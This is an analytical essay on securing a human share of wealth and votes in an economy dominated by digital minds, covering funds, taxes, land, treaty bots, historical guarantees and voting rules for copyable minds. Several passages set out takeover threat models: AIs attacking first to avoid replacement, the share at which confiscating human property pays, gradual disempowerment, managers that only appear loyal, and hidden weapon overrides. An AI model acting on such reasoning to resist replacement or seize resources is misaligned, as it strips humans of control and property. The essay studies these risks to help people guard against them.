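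In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson objects that ownership may stop mattering. If robots can do everything, he argues, everyone can have everything, no matter who owns the robots. He also finds it implausible that AI this capable would remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He expects people to keep paying for human work because a human did it. Farming's share of American employment fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% today, and workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

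Abundance would make people comfortable without giving them influence. A preference for human work could keep millions of people employed and spread money more evenly among them. But it would do little for humanity's share of all wealth, because when one human pays another for a concert, the money only moves between humans. Selling human work would raise that share only if digital minds bought it.

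### Comparing the instruments

A settlement could secure human wealth in several forms, which would dilute at very different speeds. The table shows what would happen to a 10% human holding over 20 years if capital earned 30% a year and digital owners reinvested everything.

| What humans hold, and how they use it | Human share after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Shares in the whole economy, with all income reinvested | 10% |
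| The same shares, with spending fixed at a tenth of the first year's income | 9.1% |
| The same shares, with a tenth of each year's income consumed | 5.7% |
| The same, plus an annual transfer of 0.3% of digital wealth | 10% |
| A fund that pays out its entire return for people to spend | 0.03% |
| A fixed amount of computing capacity, while the world total doubles every year | 0.00001% of capacity |
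| A tenth of all land and matter, which nobody may sell | 10% of land and matter |

A holding of company shares keeps its relative value only if it covers the whole economy, including companies that do not exist yet. A settlement could therefore give humans a fixed fraction of the shares in every new company and in every later share issue, a right that aristocrats never had over the factories built during industrialisation. Founders would have a reason to avoid this rule by organising their businesses as something other than companies, so it would have to apply to any entity that owned productive property.

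Public wealth funds could hold those shares for people who own nothing. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June with his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% levy on the stock of "systemically important" AI companies, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026). Sanders notes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the AI developer Anthropic has also proposed national funds with stakes in AI.

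A one-time levy would miss any company that became important later. Paying dividends could also shrink the public's share. *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* reports that OpenAI would use the fund's returns to pay "citizen dividends". People who had lost their wages would need that money, but whatever they spent would no longer compound. Suppose a fund owned half of all AI companies, the companies paid out everything they earned, and private owners reinvested while citizens spent. With a continuously compounded return of 30% a year, the public share would fall from 50% to under 5% in ten years. A fund meant to last should limit its payments to an amount that grows more slowly than its assets.

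A public stake may also give the public no control. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of unpaid grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 10% stake with no board seats or votes. Better Than Random's *Wind of change* reports that the shares later rose to almost six times the price the government paid. Universal Asset Owners also raise the concern that a government with a stake in an AI company would find it harder to tax that company heavily. Citizens who lived on AI dividends might be just as reluctant to tax AI companies.

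Computing capacity is more directly useful to its owners, who can use it to run digital minds that work for them, but it holds its value poorly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value each year, which would leave about 17% after five years. Drafters who want humans to have computing power should therefore give them a fraction of each year's new capacity instead of a stock of machines.

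Capital taxes can repair dilution after it has happened. As the table shows, the annual transfer needed to hold the human share at 10% is only 0.3% of digital wealth, if humans save it. The rate is low because humans start with a small share, so a small payment makes a large difference to them. Trammell and Patel want much higher capital taxes that rise with wealth, because they also want to limit inequality among individuals.

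Collecting even a small tax for centuries would be difficult. Capital can move to countries that do not tax it, and full automation would let it move faster. An investor with equal holdings in two countries might send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. With annual returns of 5%, she would have twice as much capital there as in the other within about a decade. With returns of 100%, it would happen within a year. Robot factories could also operate in international waters or in space. A country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon grow too powerful for the others to punish.

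A tax on consumption would do less to discourage saving, but a digital owner that consumed nothing would never pay it. Economists usually assume that people save so that they can eventually spend. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel discussed humans or AIs that value accumulation for its own sake. If such owners exist, a consumption tax would fall mainly on humans and speed up their dilution.

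Trammell and Patel also suggest forcing the biggest savers to spend a minimum amount, as American law requires charitable foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year. If digital owners in the example had to consume a tenth of their income, as humans do, the ratio would stay at 99 to 1. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could define spending well enough, and warns that owners might destroy vast amounts of matter and energy to meet the quota. Trammell and Patel also consider a maximum, to stop people from using up assets that their descendants will need. Limits on human spending would waste nothing, and humans could enforce them on themselves.

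Land and matter are the hardest assets to dilute over the long run because nobody can make more of them, but they would bring in little income at first. Natural resources now earn about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel think that share could stay low for a long time before rising towards 100% as technology matures and factories and solar panels fill the world. A tenth of all natural resources would therefore provide about 0.5% of world income at first and eventually close to 10%. To have much influence in the meantime, humans would also need company shares.

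Low early income would also tempt people to sell their land. The price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of Montana pasture, so a patient digital investor could buy a great deal of it before it became valuable. The settlement could forbid sales and allow only short leases. It would also have to exempt reserved land from any tax based on its most profitable use, because a person whose flat had room for several hundred server racks could never afford the tax.

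### Earth as a human territory

Reserving Earth for humans would protect their home, whatever happened to their investments. Hanson thinks something like this could happen without a rule. He told MIT IDE that ems would gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the planet to humans, "at least for a while".

Drafters should not count on digital minds leaving Earth altogether. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without noticeable delays. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which would feel like 43 minutes to these ems. Hanson concludes that their speed would strongly discourage space travel, so the fastest minds might be the least willing to leave.

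Their cities could make the planet uninhabitable without taking any more land. If energy use kept pace with wealth in the earlier example, then after about 35 years the economy would release as much heat as Earth receives from the Sun. To keep Earth fit for humans, a settlement would have to limit energy use long before then, including the energy used by human-owned computers.

Earth would be a very poor substitute for a share of everything else. It receives about four parts in 10³⁰ of the starlight a civilisation could ever reach. A settlement should give humans Earth as a home, in addition to whatever percentage of everything else they receive.

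### How failure would first show

The human share of wealth changes slowly while humans are far ahead. In the example that starts at 99 to 1, it falls only from 99% to 98.7% in the first ten years, a change small enough to be measurement error. Over the same period, the ratio of human to digital wealth falls by 26%, from 99 to 73. Statisticians should therefore publish every year both the ratio and the gap between the growth rates of human and digital wealth.

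Humans' share of new wealth would give an even earlier warning. If humans owned 98% of existing companies but only 60% of those founded this year, their overall share would soon fall toward 60%. It would also be a bad sign if more of the growth were happening in private companies, because a public fund might not be able to buy into them.

A central question in *What remains scarce after AGI*, Patel's interview with Trammell and Imas, is whether labour's share of income will fall from its traditional 60%. That figure could mislead if digital minds earned wages, because it could stay at 60% while humans earned nothing. Governments would therefore have to report human pay separately.

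In a podcast interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Trammell discussed another measure, which is whether capital is becoming truly self-replicating. One way to track this would be to add up the hours of human work that go into a new robot, including mining the materials and making and moving the parts. As that total approached zero, factories could multiply without people, and any difference in saving rates would compound much faster.

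The remaining signs would come from human behaviour. Families might ask for permission to sell reserved land, or voters might demand that their fund's dividend grow faster than its assets. Both measures would be popular, but the people who lost most from them might not have been born yet. A settlement could respond automatically, for example by freezing dividend increases whenever the ratio of human to digital wealth had fallen for three years in a row.

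## Protecting the claim from confiscation and from its managers

A rule that reserves land for humans, or gives them a fraction of every new company, works only while the strongest parties obey it. Expropriation, the taking of property by force or by a change of law, could suddenly wipe out wealth that a careful fund had preserved over a century. Humans could also keep legal title to everything they own while the systems that manage it come to make all the decisions.

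### Why stronger minds might respect human property

Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of future machines and too little about the law those machines will share with us. He compares the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she cares less about the locals' opinions than about whether they will rob her. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their savings, though not at the centre of events. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he adds that modest savings today could keep many descendants alive, provided property rights stay secure.

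In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to examine how humans and AIs might come to share such a law. Today, the company that makes an AI system owns it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and a capable AI that expects this has good reason to resist. Each side then does best by attacking first, although both would be better off at peace.

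They doubt that a promise not to switch AIs off would solve this, because humans could withdraw it whenever it suited them. They would instead give AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. An AI could then sell a cancer cure for computing time. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue. But billions of small trades would each benefit both sides, and both would lose those benefits in a war. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expected an attack would still do best to attack first.

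Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Salib and Goldstein point out that fighting is then worth 40% to each side, so both should prefer an equal split. The same reasoning covers unequal opponents. If digital minds would win with probability q, and the war would destroy a fraction d of everything, they gain by attacking only if the human share is larger than

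1 − q(1 − d)

If digital minds had a 99% chance of winning and the war destroyed 20%, the threshold would be 20.8%, and a human share of 10% would be safe. If they had a 99.9% chance and the war destroyed 1%, the threshold would be 1.1%, and a 10% share would invite attack. If victory were certain and the war destroyed nothing, the threshold would be zero, so any human share would be unsafe.

Trade discourages war only while humans have something to sell. Land and minerals would protect humans only until they had sold them, so in the long run Salib and Goldstein rely on human labour. They accept that comparative advantage fails if humans use up whatever the AI is short of, such as energy. But an AI short of chips might give humans energy in exchange for looking after its servers, and save its chips for better uses. A simple robot that needed very few chips could do the same work, though.

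Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even if human labour were worthless, AIs with savings would have a reason not to confiscate human property, because they would have to wonder whether they would be next. He gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth, apart from federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust property afterwards. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed and Lenin soon retreated. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he argues that AIs should have property rights so that they come to depend on the same system that protects human property.

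This fear gives digital minds another reason not to confiscate human wealth. If they were certain to succeed in robbing humans, but the loss of trust would shrink their economy by 10%, they would gain nothing by taking a share smaller than 10%.

### Why they might single humans out

Property owners won't fear being robbed next if everyone understands why the victims were an exception. Assadi considers three ways AIs could rob humans without putting each other at risk. A single superintelligence could own everything, leaving no other owners to worry. AIs that were much better than humans at coordinating could respect only each other's property. Or AIs could reserve property rights for themselves simply because they are AIs.

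A single superintelligence would probably have to pull ahead very quickly. In an essay last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5–10%, partly because the supply of chips would be fixed during it. He doubts that better coordination leads to robbery within a shared legal system, since Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. On the possibility of a rule that favours AIs as such, he thinks most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, but that treating AIs as slaves would make the division between AIs and humans more dangerous.

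Assadi's historical examples are less reassuring than he suggests. The United States forced the Cherokee off their land in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting its offers, which made later wars worse. But settlers still trusted each other's deeds to the land they had taken, and bought, sold and mortgaged it, because they knew the government would not treat them as it had treated the Cherokee. He accepts that the colonists who destroyed Tasmanian society may have gained from it, and concludes that the danger is greatest when a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs meets humans suddenly.

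A rule that allowed confiscation only from biological humans would threaten other owners very little, because no digital mind will become a biological human. But digital minds could become obsolete. If the law protected every owner who no longer produced anything, confiscating humans' property would also threaten obsolete minds living on their savings, and any mind that expected to become obsolete.

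The best protections against dilution, such as land that nobody may sell and a fixed fraction of every new company, would belong to humans alone, so digital minds could repeal them without endangering anything of their own. Ordinary shares would be harder to single out for confiscation but easier to dilute. Humans could hold both kinds of asset, and the settlement could offer retired digital minds the same protections.

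Shared law is also a poor substitute for goodwill. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of having a world economy that wanted above all to please you. Hanson objects that proving an AI and all its successors benign would take extremely strict controls. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposes contracts under which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. One commenter replied that property is a social convention. If so, such a contract would protect the older generation only as far as the younger one was willing to enforce it.

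### What US law allows AIs to own

Several American states have moved against AI property rights. Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and sue. In 2024 Utah forbade its public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, along with animals, plants and bodies of water. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning land, patents or bank accounts and from serving as company directors.

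Bans on AI ownership would keep wealth formally in human hands. Zvi Mowshowitz expects AIs to end up with everything if the law lets them own property, and Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership among their possible remedies, though mostly as a stopgap. But an AI that can't own anything would have no property to lose if property law collapsed. A ban by itself also wouldn't stop an AI from running a company whose human owners sign whatever it drafts.

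Salib and Goldstein suggest a middle course in which AIs could own property and trade, but could not copy themselves freely, improve themselves without human oversight or keep their activities private. AIs would also have to report how they used computing power, and could not buy weapons or political influence. They would not need the vote, since American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies that cannot vote. Governments seldom tax such companies out of business, because both sides would lose the trade. If nobody gained by trading with humans who had lost their political power, those humans would be less secure than the foreign companies.

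Property rights could also help an AI become strong enough to stop cooperating. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because their model predicts that conflict is almost certain without these rights. That prediction depends on AIs being strategic, at odds with human goals and hard to control. Drafters who expect more cooperative AIs would have less reason to grant property rights early.

### Ten upheavals a year

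Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and expropriations could continue at their historical rate, but in the faster time that digital minds experience. Suppose a society of digital minds runs at 1,000 times human speed and has one such upheaval per century of its own experience. Each calendar year would contain ten of those centuries, so humans would live through ten upheavals a year, or 800 in an 80-year life.

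One upheaval a century is a risk of about 1% a year. With 1,000 subjective years in each calendar year, the chance of getting through one calendar year without an upheaval would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90% chance of a quiet calendar century, humans would need the risk per subjective year, p, to satisfy

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9

This gives a p of about one in a million, roughly 9,500 times lower than 1%. Nobody could confirm from experience that a society was this stable. Statisticians would need nearly three million subjective years of records without a single upheaval, or about 2,850 calendar years, to be 95% confident that the risk was this low.

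The calculation assumes that upheavals become more frequent in proportion to the speed of thought. But armies also need factories and fuel, which do not speed up just because minds do. The frequency of upheavals might instead depend on the rate of economic growth. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that the economy could double about every month in a world of emulations, compared with every 15 years now. At today's growth rate, one upheaval per century is one per 6.7 doublings, so with monthly doublings humans would face about two a year. But growth cannot continue for ever. Ord's figures allow about 111 more doublings of energy use, and if wealth grew in line with energy use, there would be only about 17 more upheavals in all.

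Humans could also survive upheavals that didn't affect their property. If only one in a hundred did, digital society could have an upheaval every 9,500 subjective years and humans would still have a 90% chance of going a calendar century without one affecting their property. This is a good reason to keep the human claim out of digital politics as far as possible.

It is hard to know whether digital societies would be more or less stable than ours. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who massacres a human population destroys what it produces, while one who replaces a digital population can keep the hardware running. One software flaw could also expose millions of copies at once. But exact copies of the minds that guard a constitution could keep enforcing it without dying or changing their views. A drafter who is 60% sure that such institutions would last, and expects ordinary instability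 if they don't, should put the chance of a century without upheaval at no more than about 60%, however small the yearly risk if they do last.

### Keeping the title and losing control

Humans could lose control of their property without any upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen in the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI tries to seize power.

A firm that waits for human approval decides more slowly than a rival that doesn't. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, while AI labour has few equivalent costs. As people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, fewer of them can check how well AI does it. The trustees of a human fund would face the same pressure to defer to AI, and might soon approve whatever their much faster manager proposed.

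The same could happen to states once AI firms provided their revenue and machines did their policing. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Property rights depend heavily on how laws are interpreted. If only machines could understand the law, an owner might not know that a new interpretation had made her title worthless.

Kulveit and colleagues think culture has partly protected people because ideas needed human hosts, and an idea that ruined its hosts tended to die out with them. AI systems can now create ideas and pass them on. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which took on the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm.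 It spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, and other ideas that spread this way could persuade people to sign away their rights legally.

Using one of these institutions to repair another can make matters worse. A state that censors AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they think of the state. If a state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people rely for money on a state that no longer needs them. A reserved share held as property therefore protects humans better than an annual payment from the government.

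*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or a crisis made governments step in, the drift might stop while economies still needed people. This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but a weaker reason not to prepare, because progress could resume and a settlement would have to last for centuries.

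One could also object that loyal AIs would warn their owners. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI followed its instructions. Each owner would gain by delegating more, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. This explains why loyal managers might not prevent the drift, but not why they would hide it. If asked, they could report when human approval had stopped mattering, and they could help humans agree on common limits. It is harder to tell a loyal manager from one that only appears loyal.

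Pension savers own companies they could not run, but they have some control because they can move their money or replace its managers. Trustees of a human fund could protect the same power by keeping a rival manager ready and handing it the accounts at random intervals. If the fund could not survive the change, the trustees would know that they had already lost control. They could also publish how often they rejected the manager's advice. At the national level, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and how complex legislation has become. They also say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

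### Treaty bots

A treaty bot is an AI that all parties to an agreement trust to enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level general intelligence. They describe two ways to build one. Both sides could design it together and make sure they both understood it, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Alternatively, the less capable side could design it and the more capable side could inspect it, but this fails if the less capable side can't build a good enough bot.

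Humans would be the less capable side, so either failure could happen to them. They could ask AIs they trusted to design or inspect the bot, but the settlement's safety would then depend on those AIs.

Exact copies of a bot would not drift over generations as human courts do, but they would all share any flaw. Suppose three bots guard the settlement and decide by majority, and each has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that at least two are flawed is 1% if all three are copies, but about 0.03% if their designs are independent. Drafters should therefore commission different designs from rival developers.

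A bot without any means of force could not enforce its decisions, but one with enough force to defeat every other party would be the new ruler, and could enforce bad terms as reliably as good ones. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could protect minorities or preserve a tyranny, and advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. Giving the bot a narrow task would reduce the danger. For example, its only task could be to block transfers of human land, under terms that humans could amend by a slow procedure.

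### A friendly majority and joint control of force

Humans would need less enforcement if designers created mostly digital minds that wanted the settlement to last. Bostrom and Shulman would take the most care with the preferences of the most powerful minds. Even a weak preference might be enough if the human share were small. If humans held a tenth of everything, confiscating it would make digital minds 11% richer, so they would have to value keeping their word more than that gain. The gain would be only 0.01% if humans held 0.01%.

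Digital minds that support the settlement may not remain the majority. If 1% of digital minds opposed it and their numbers grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would equal its supporters in number after about 46 years. The settlement would have to limit copying to prevent this. Weapons also matter more than numbers, since a billion friendly office workers could not stop a hostile army.

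Bostrom and Shulman would therefore allow autonomous armies and police only under the joint control of several groups, with safeguards against a coup. If every group had to approve every operation, humans could block an attack on themselves, but any other group could block an operation to defend humans. If a majority were enough, the other groups could outvote humans. A settlement could require unanimity for any operation against human territory and a majority for defending it.

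Voting rules are useless if the weapons contain a secret override, so humans would also need to inspect the weapons. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with published source code that could examine private hardware, report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else. Humans would still need a way to check that the inspector was running the published code.

Salib and Goldstein propose a more drastic deterrent, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. They think this would hurt AIs badly and people only modestly. That may be true today, but in a fully automated economy the same chips would run farms and hospitals. If the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off by accident each year, it would have about a 10% chance of doing so in a century. It would also stop deterring digital minds once they had chip factories it could not reach.

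### Three guarantees that history has tested

India's princes had about as strong a written guarantee as a state can give. After independence in 1947, the rulers of more than 500 states joined India and surrendered their territories. In return, the government promised them privy purses, tax-free annual payments that the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. In 1970, a bill to abolish the purses fell short of the required two-thirds majority in the upper house by a fraction of a vote. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes, but the Supreme Court ruled this unlawful. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an early election, won a large majority, and had the constitution amended in December 1971 to abolish the purses.

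By then the purses cost only about 48 million rupees a year, a trivial part of public spending, but they were abolished anyway. The princes had given up their land and armies at the start, so they had nothing left to withhold. They were also a hereditary class that other Indians could never join, so abolishing their payments set a limited precedent. The court and the two-thirds rule delayed abolition by about a year.

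Japan's samurai lost their stipends more quickly. The new imperial government took over these hereditary payments in 1871, when it abolished the feudal domains, and they consumed around a third of its revenue. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a warrior class. In 1876 it made the samurai exchange their stipends for government bonds. Those with the largest stipends received bonds worth about five years' income, and the 5% interest replaced only a quarter of that income. Those with the smallest received bonds worth up to 14 years' income, and the 7% interest replaced nearly all of it, at least until inflation reduced the value of the interest payments. Samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, and a largely conscript army defeated them.

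The government stopped depending on the samurai before it cut their income. It also treated the poorest samurai, who were the most numerous, better than the rest, which presumably made a united revolt less likely. A digital civilisation could do the same to humans by first replacing any human guards and officials, then buying out the reserved share on terms most people would accept.

Bavaria's former royal family, the Wittelsbachs, did much better. They lost the throne in 1918, and both they and the new republic claimed the palaces, forests and art. A 1923 settlement divided the property and put part of it into a foundation for the family's benefit. Three years later, 14.5 million Germans voted to confiscate the property of all the former ruling houses, and about 600,000 voted against. The proposal failed because it needed votes from half of all eligible voters, about 20 million people. The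 foundation also outlasted the Nazi regime, which sent members of the family to concentration camps. In recent years it has paid the family about €14 million a year.

The Wittelsbach foundation had its own land and buildings, so no finance minister had to find the money each year, as India's finance minister did. The state also had something to lose from reopening the settlement, because it confirmed the state's title to disputed property. Drafters could copy both features by giving humans assets instead of payments, and by making digital minds' title to most of the cosmic endowment depend on the document that protects the human share. But the Wittelsbachs kept their income after they had stopped ruling. Humans who wanted to keep real power would be asking for more, and digital minds would have a stronger motive to take it away.

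## Writing voting rules for a population that can copy itself

Property let the Wittelsbachs live well after they stopped ruling. Humans who wanted to keep governing would also need votes, and an equal vote for every mind would give them almost no power. If 8 billion humans shared an electorate with 8 trillion digital minds, humans would cast 0.1% of the votes. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to control welfare payments and property law, and therefore every protection for a share of resources reserved for humans.

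### Why one person, one vote fails

Anyone who could afford enough copies could buy an election long before digital minds outnumbered humans. In 2024, Kamala Harris would have become US president with about 230,000 more votes in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. If a loyal digital voter cost $1,000 to create and register, a backer could have supplied those votes for $230 million, which is less than Elon Musk spent on the campaign.

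The legal scholar Ryan Calo called the dilemma the "Copy or Vote Paradox" in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He imagined a self-aware AI that has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right. The AI claims the right to reproduce, which it can do only by copying itself. Its copies want to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually they want to vote. Legislators would have to take away either the right to copy or the right to vote. Bostrom and Shulman likewise conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify one person, one vote.

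Even counting the voters would be difficult. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that "one person, one vote" assumes that each citizen remains a single individual in a more or less continuous body. An AI system that can copy itself and merge with its copies may not contain any definite number of persons. A mind that ran as 1,000 copies on polling day and merged back into one the next day could claim 1,000 votes or one, and neither claim would be obviously wrong.

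Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed of thought seems feasible but would need intrusive monitoring. Under speed weighting, an owner could not gain votes by replacing one fast mind with 1,000 slow ones, because hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed. But speed weighting would come close to allotting votes by wealth, and humans would be among the slowest voters.

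Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 million different digital minds, each running as a million copies at 1,000 times human speed. The human share of the vote depends almost entirely on how the law treats the copies.

| Rule | Humans' share of the votes |
|---|---|
| One vote for each running mind | 0.1% |
| Votes weighted by speed of thought | 0.0001% |
| Copies share their original's vote | 99.9% |
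| Only humans vote | 100% |
| A fixed human bloc of one tenth | 10% |

### Keeping the vote for humans

If only humans could vote, they would keep every elected power of government, however many digital minds there were. But this rule would also exclude minds that might be very like ours. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* imagines Emma, a digital mind whose mental makeup resembles an ordinary adult's. She must obey laws she cannot vote on, and the company that made her does not let her develop political views in case they anger its users. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect them. Anyone who accepts the non-discrimination principles would need a reason to exclude her other than that she runs on chips.

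Public opinion might support the exclusion at first. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist but only 30% would favour giving them civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for giving digital people the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The vote is an obvious candidate. Drafters have good reason to grant it later than other rights, because a government can extend the franchise at any time but could hardly take it back from a majority.

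If only humans could vote, registrars would have to verify who was human. *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology?* describes the threat from sock puppets (multiple fake identities run by one person) and automated bot armies, and argues that digital systems must be able to recognise real people. One fake registration for every real human would cut humans' share of the vote to half. In-person registration would prevent this until artificial bodies could pass for human.

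The definition of a human could also exclude people who ought to vote. *Human Enhancements and Voting* separates moderate enhancements, which leave a person "still human", from extreme ones. It quotes the Dred Scott decision of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans whose ancestors had been sold as slaves were not citizens. If officials could decide that a brain implant had made someone non-human, they could similarly remove opponents from the roll. The law could avoid this by letting anyone born with the right to vote keep it through any later change, including emulation. But an emulated human could make copies, so even a human-only franchise would need a rule about copying.

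### Making copies share a vote

In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, one commenter proposed that anyone who makes a copy should divide their vote with it. The total number of votes would never rise, so nobody could gain votes by copying themselves. If someone made 999 copies, each of the 1,000 minds would have a thousandth of a vote.

An owner could get around this by changing each copy slightly and registering it as a new mind. The law could require a minimum difference, but another commenter thought such a test would be too easy to hack. An owner might give each copy different tastes in music and food but the same politics. If the government instead required copies to differ in politics, it would be deciding how people voted, and a third commenter saw little difference between this and abolishing elections.

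A safer rule would ignore resemblance and consider only who made the mind. Anyone who created one, whether by copying, editing or training it from scratch, would have to give it part of a vote they already held. Companies have no votes, so their products would start without any. This would close the loophole for near-copies, but it would be harsher on digital minds than current rules are on human children, who get a whole vote at eighteen even if they agree with their parents about everything. After fifty years of independent life, a copy might have little in common with its original and still have only a thousandth of a vote.

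A more unusual proposal from the same discussion would replace elected leaders with a composite mind built from memories that every citizen contributed. The builders would merge duplicate memories, so copies with nearly identical pasts would get no more representation than one person. A group would gain influence through varied experience rather than numbers. But fast minds would gather new experience far more quickly than humans, and whoever decided which memories were duplicates would have enormous power.

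### Limiting the number of voters

Laws could instead restrict copying or make new copies wait before they can vote. Stone's *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences* imagines a seventeen-year-old AI that wants to be president and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, the AI is old enough to stand for president and its copies are old enough to vote. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 presidential election, so the copies could outvote all of them. A waiting period would still stop minds from multiplying just before an election and merging afterwards. The law would have to count calendar years, though, because a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience eighteen years in less than a week.

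The bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, which would cover a new mind's living costs, would do little to stop vote buying. If the bond were $100,000 and money earned 5% a year, each digital voter would cost the backer $5,000 a year in lost interest. The 230,000 voters in the American example would cost $1.15 billion a year. A large company could afford that, and the backer would eventually get the bonds back.

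Quotas can limit the number of digital voters directly, but they should cap the total rather than the number added each year. Suppose the human population stays at 8 billion, with 100 million births and 100 million deaths a year, and the law allows one new digital voter for every human birth. If digital minds never die, they will have half the votes after 80 years and nine tenths after 720.

Any quota must also specify how to treat minds created illegally. One commenter in *Ideas wanted* predicted either a huge class of copies without votes or a huge underworld, which the government would brutally repress because it would have to give full rights to any copy it found. Bostrom and Shulman accept limits on the political power of illegal copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. Another commenter would transfer all of the original's property and rights to the illegal copy. That would deter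 someone who wanted to keep them, but not a mind equally happy for its copy to have them.

### A fixed human bloc

A settlement could give humans a fixed share of the votes, such as a tenth, so that digital minds could not reduce it by copying themselves. The human bloc's power would still depend on how the other nine tenths voted.

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power by counting how often a voter is critical, across every combination of voters that could pass a measure. A voter is critical to a combination if the measure would fail without them. Their index is their count divided by the sum of all voters' counts.

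Suppose a measure needs 51 votes out of 100. Humans have 10, and two rival digital blocs, A and B, have 45 each.

| Who votes for the measure | Votes | Who is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and A | 55 | Humans and A |
| Humans and B | 55 | Humans and B |
| A and B | 90 | A and B |
| All three | 100 | Nobody |

Each voter accounts for two of the six times that any voter is critical, so each has an index of one third. Humans, with 10 votes, have as much power as A or B, with 45 each. If A and B merge into a bloc of 90, that bloc can pass anything alone. Humans are then never critical, so their index falls to zero, although they still have 10 votes.

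Humans could lose all their voting power without a full merger. If five votes moved from B to A, A would have 50 and would still need a partner to win. The power indices would be 60% for A and 20% each for B and humans. If one more vote moved, A would have 51 and could win alone, leaving B and humans with no power.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it may overstate human influence. In the example with two equal blocs, humans decide the result only when A and B disagree. This would happen half the time if the blocs voted independently, but only 5% of the time if they agreed on 95% of measures. A and B could also settle their differences privately before voting. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans, each made up of all the copies of one person, to dominate em politics. Such shifts would help a human bloc, but he also expects ems to try many ways of limiting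 these coalitions.

In 1867, New Zealand's parliament reserved four seats for Māori, who would have had about fifteen if seats had been allocated by population. The number stayed at four until the 1990s, when a new law tied it to the number of voters who chose the Māori electoral roll. It has since risen to seven. Linking seats to a group's size helps a growing group, but it would quickly reduce humans' share of seats to almost nothing as digital minds copied themselves.

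After the 2008 election, the centre-right National Party had 58 of 122 seats. It could reach a majority with either the five members of the Māori Party, all from Māori seats, or the five from ACT, a party to its right. National had planned to abolish the Māori seats, but promised the Māori Party not to do so without Māori consent. In 2011 the government also replaced a law that had stopped Māori from claiming customary title to the coast in court. In 2023 the party, by then called Te Pāti Māori, won six seats, one more than in 2008, but it lost its bargaining power because three other parties had a majority without it. Those three parties abolished the Māori Health Authority the next year.

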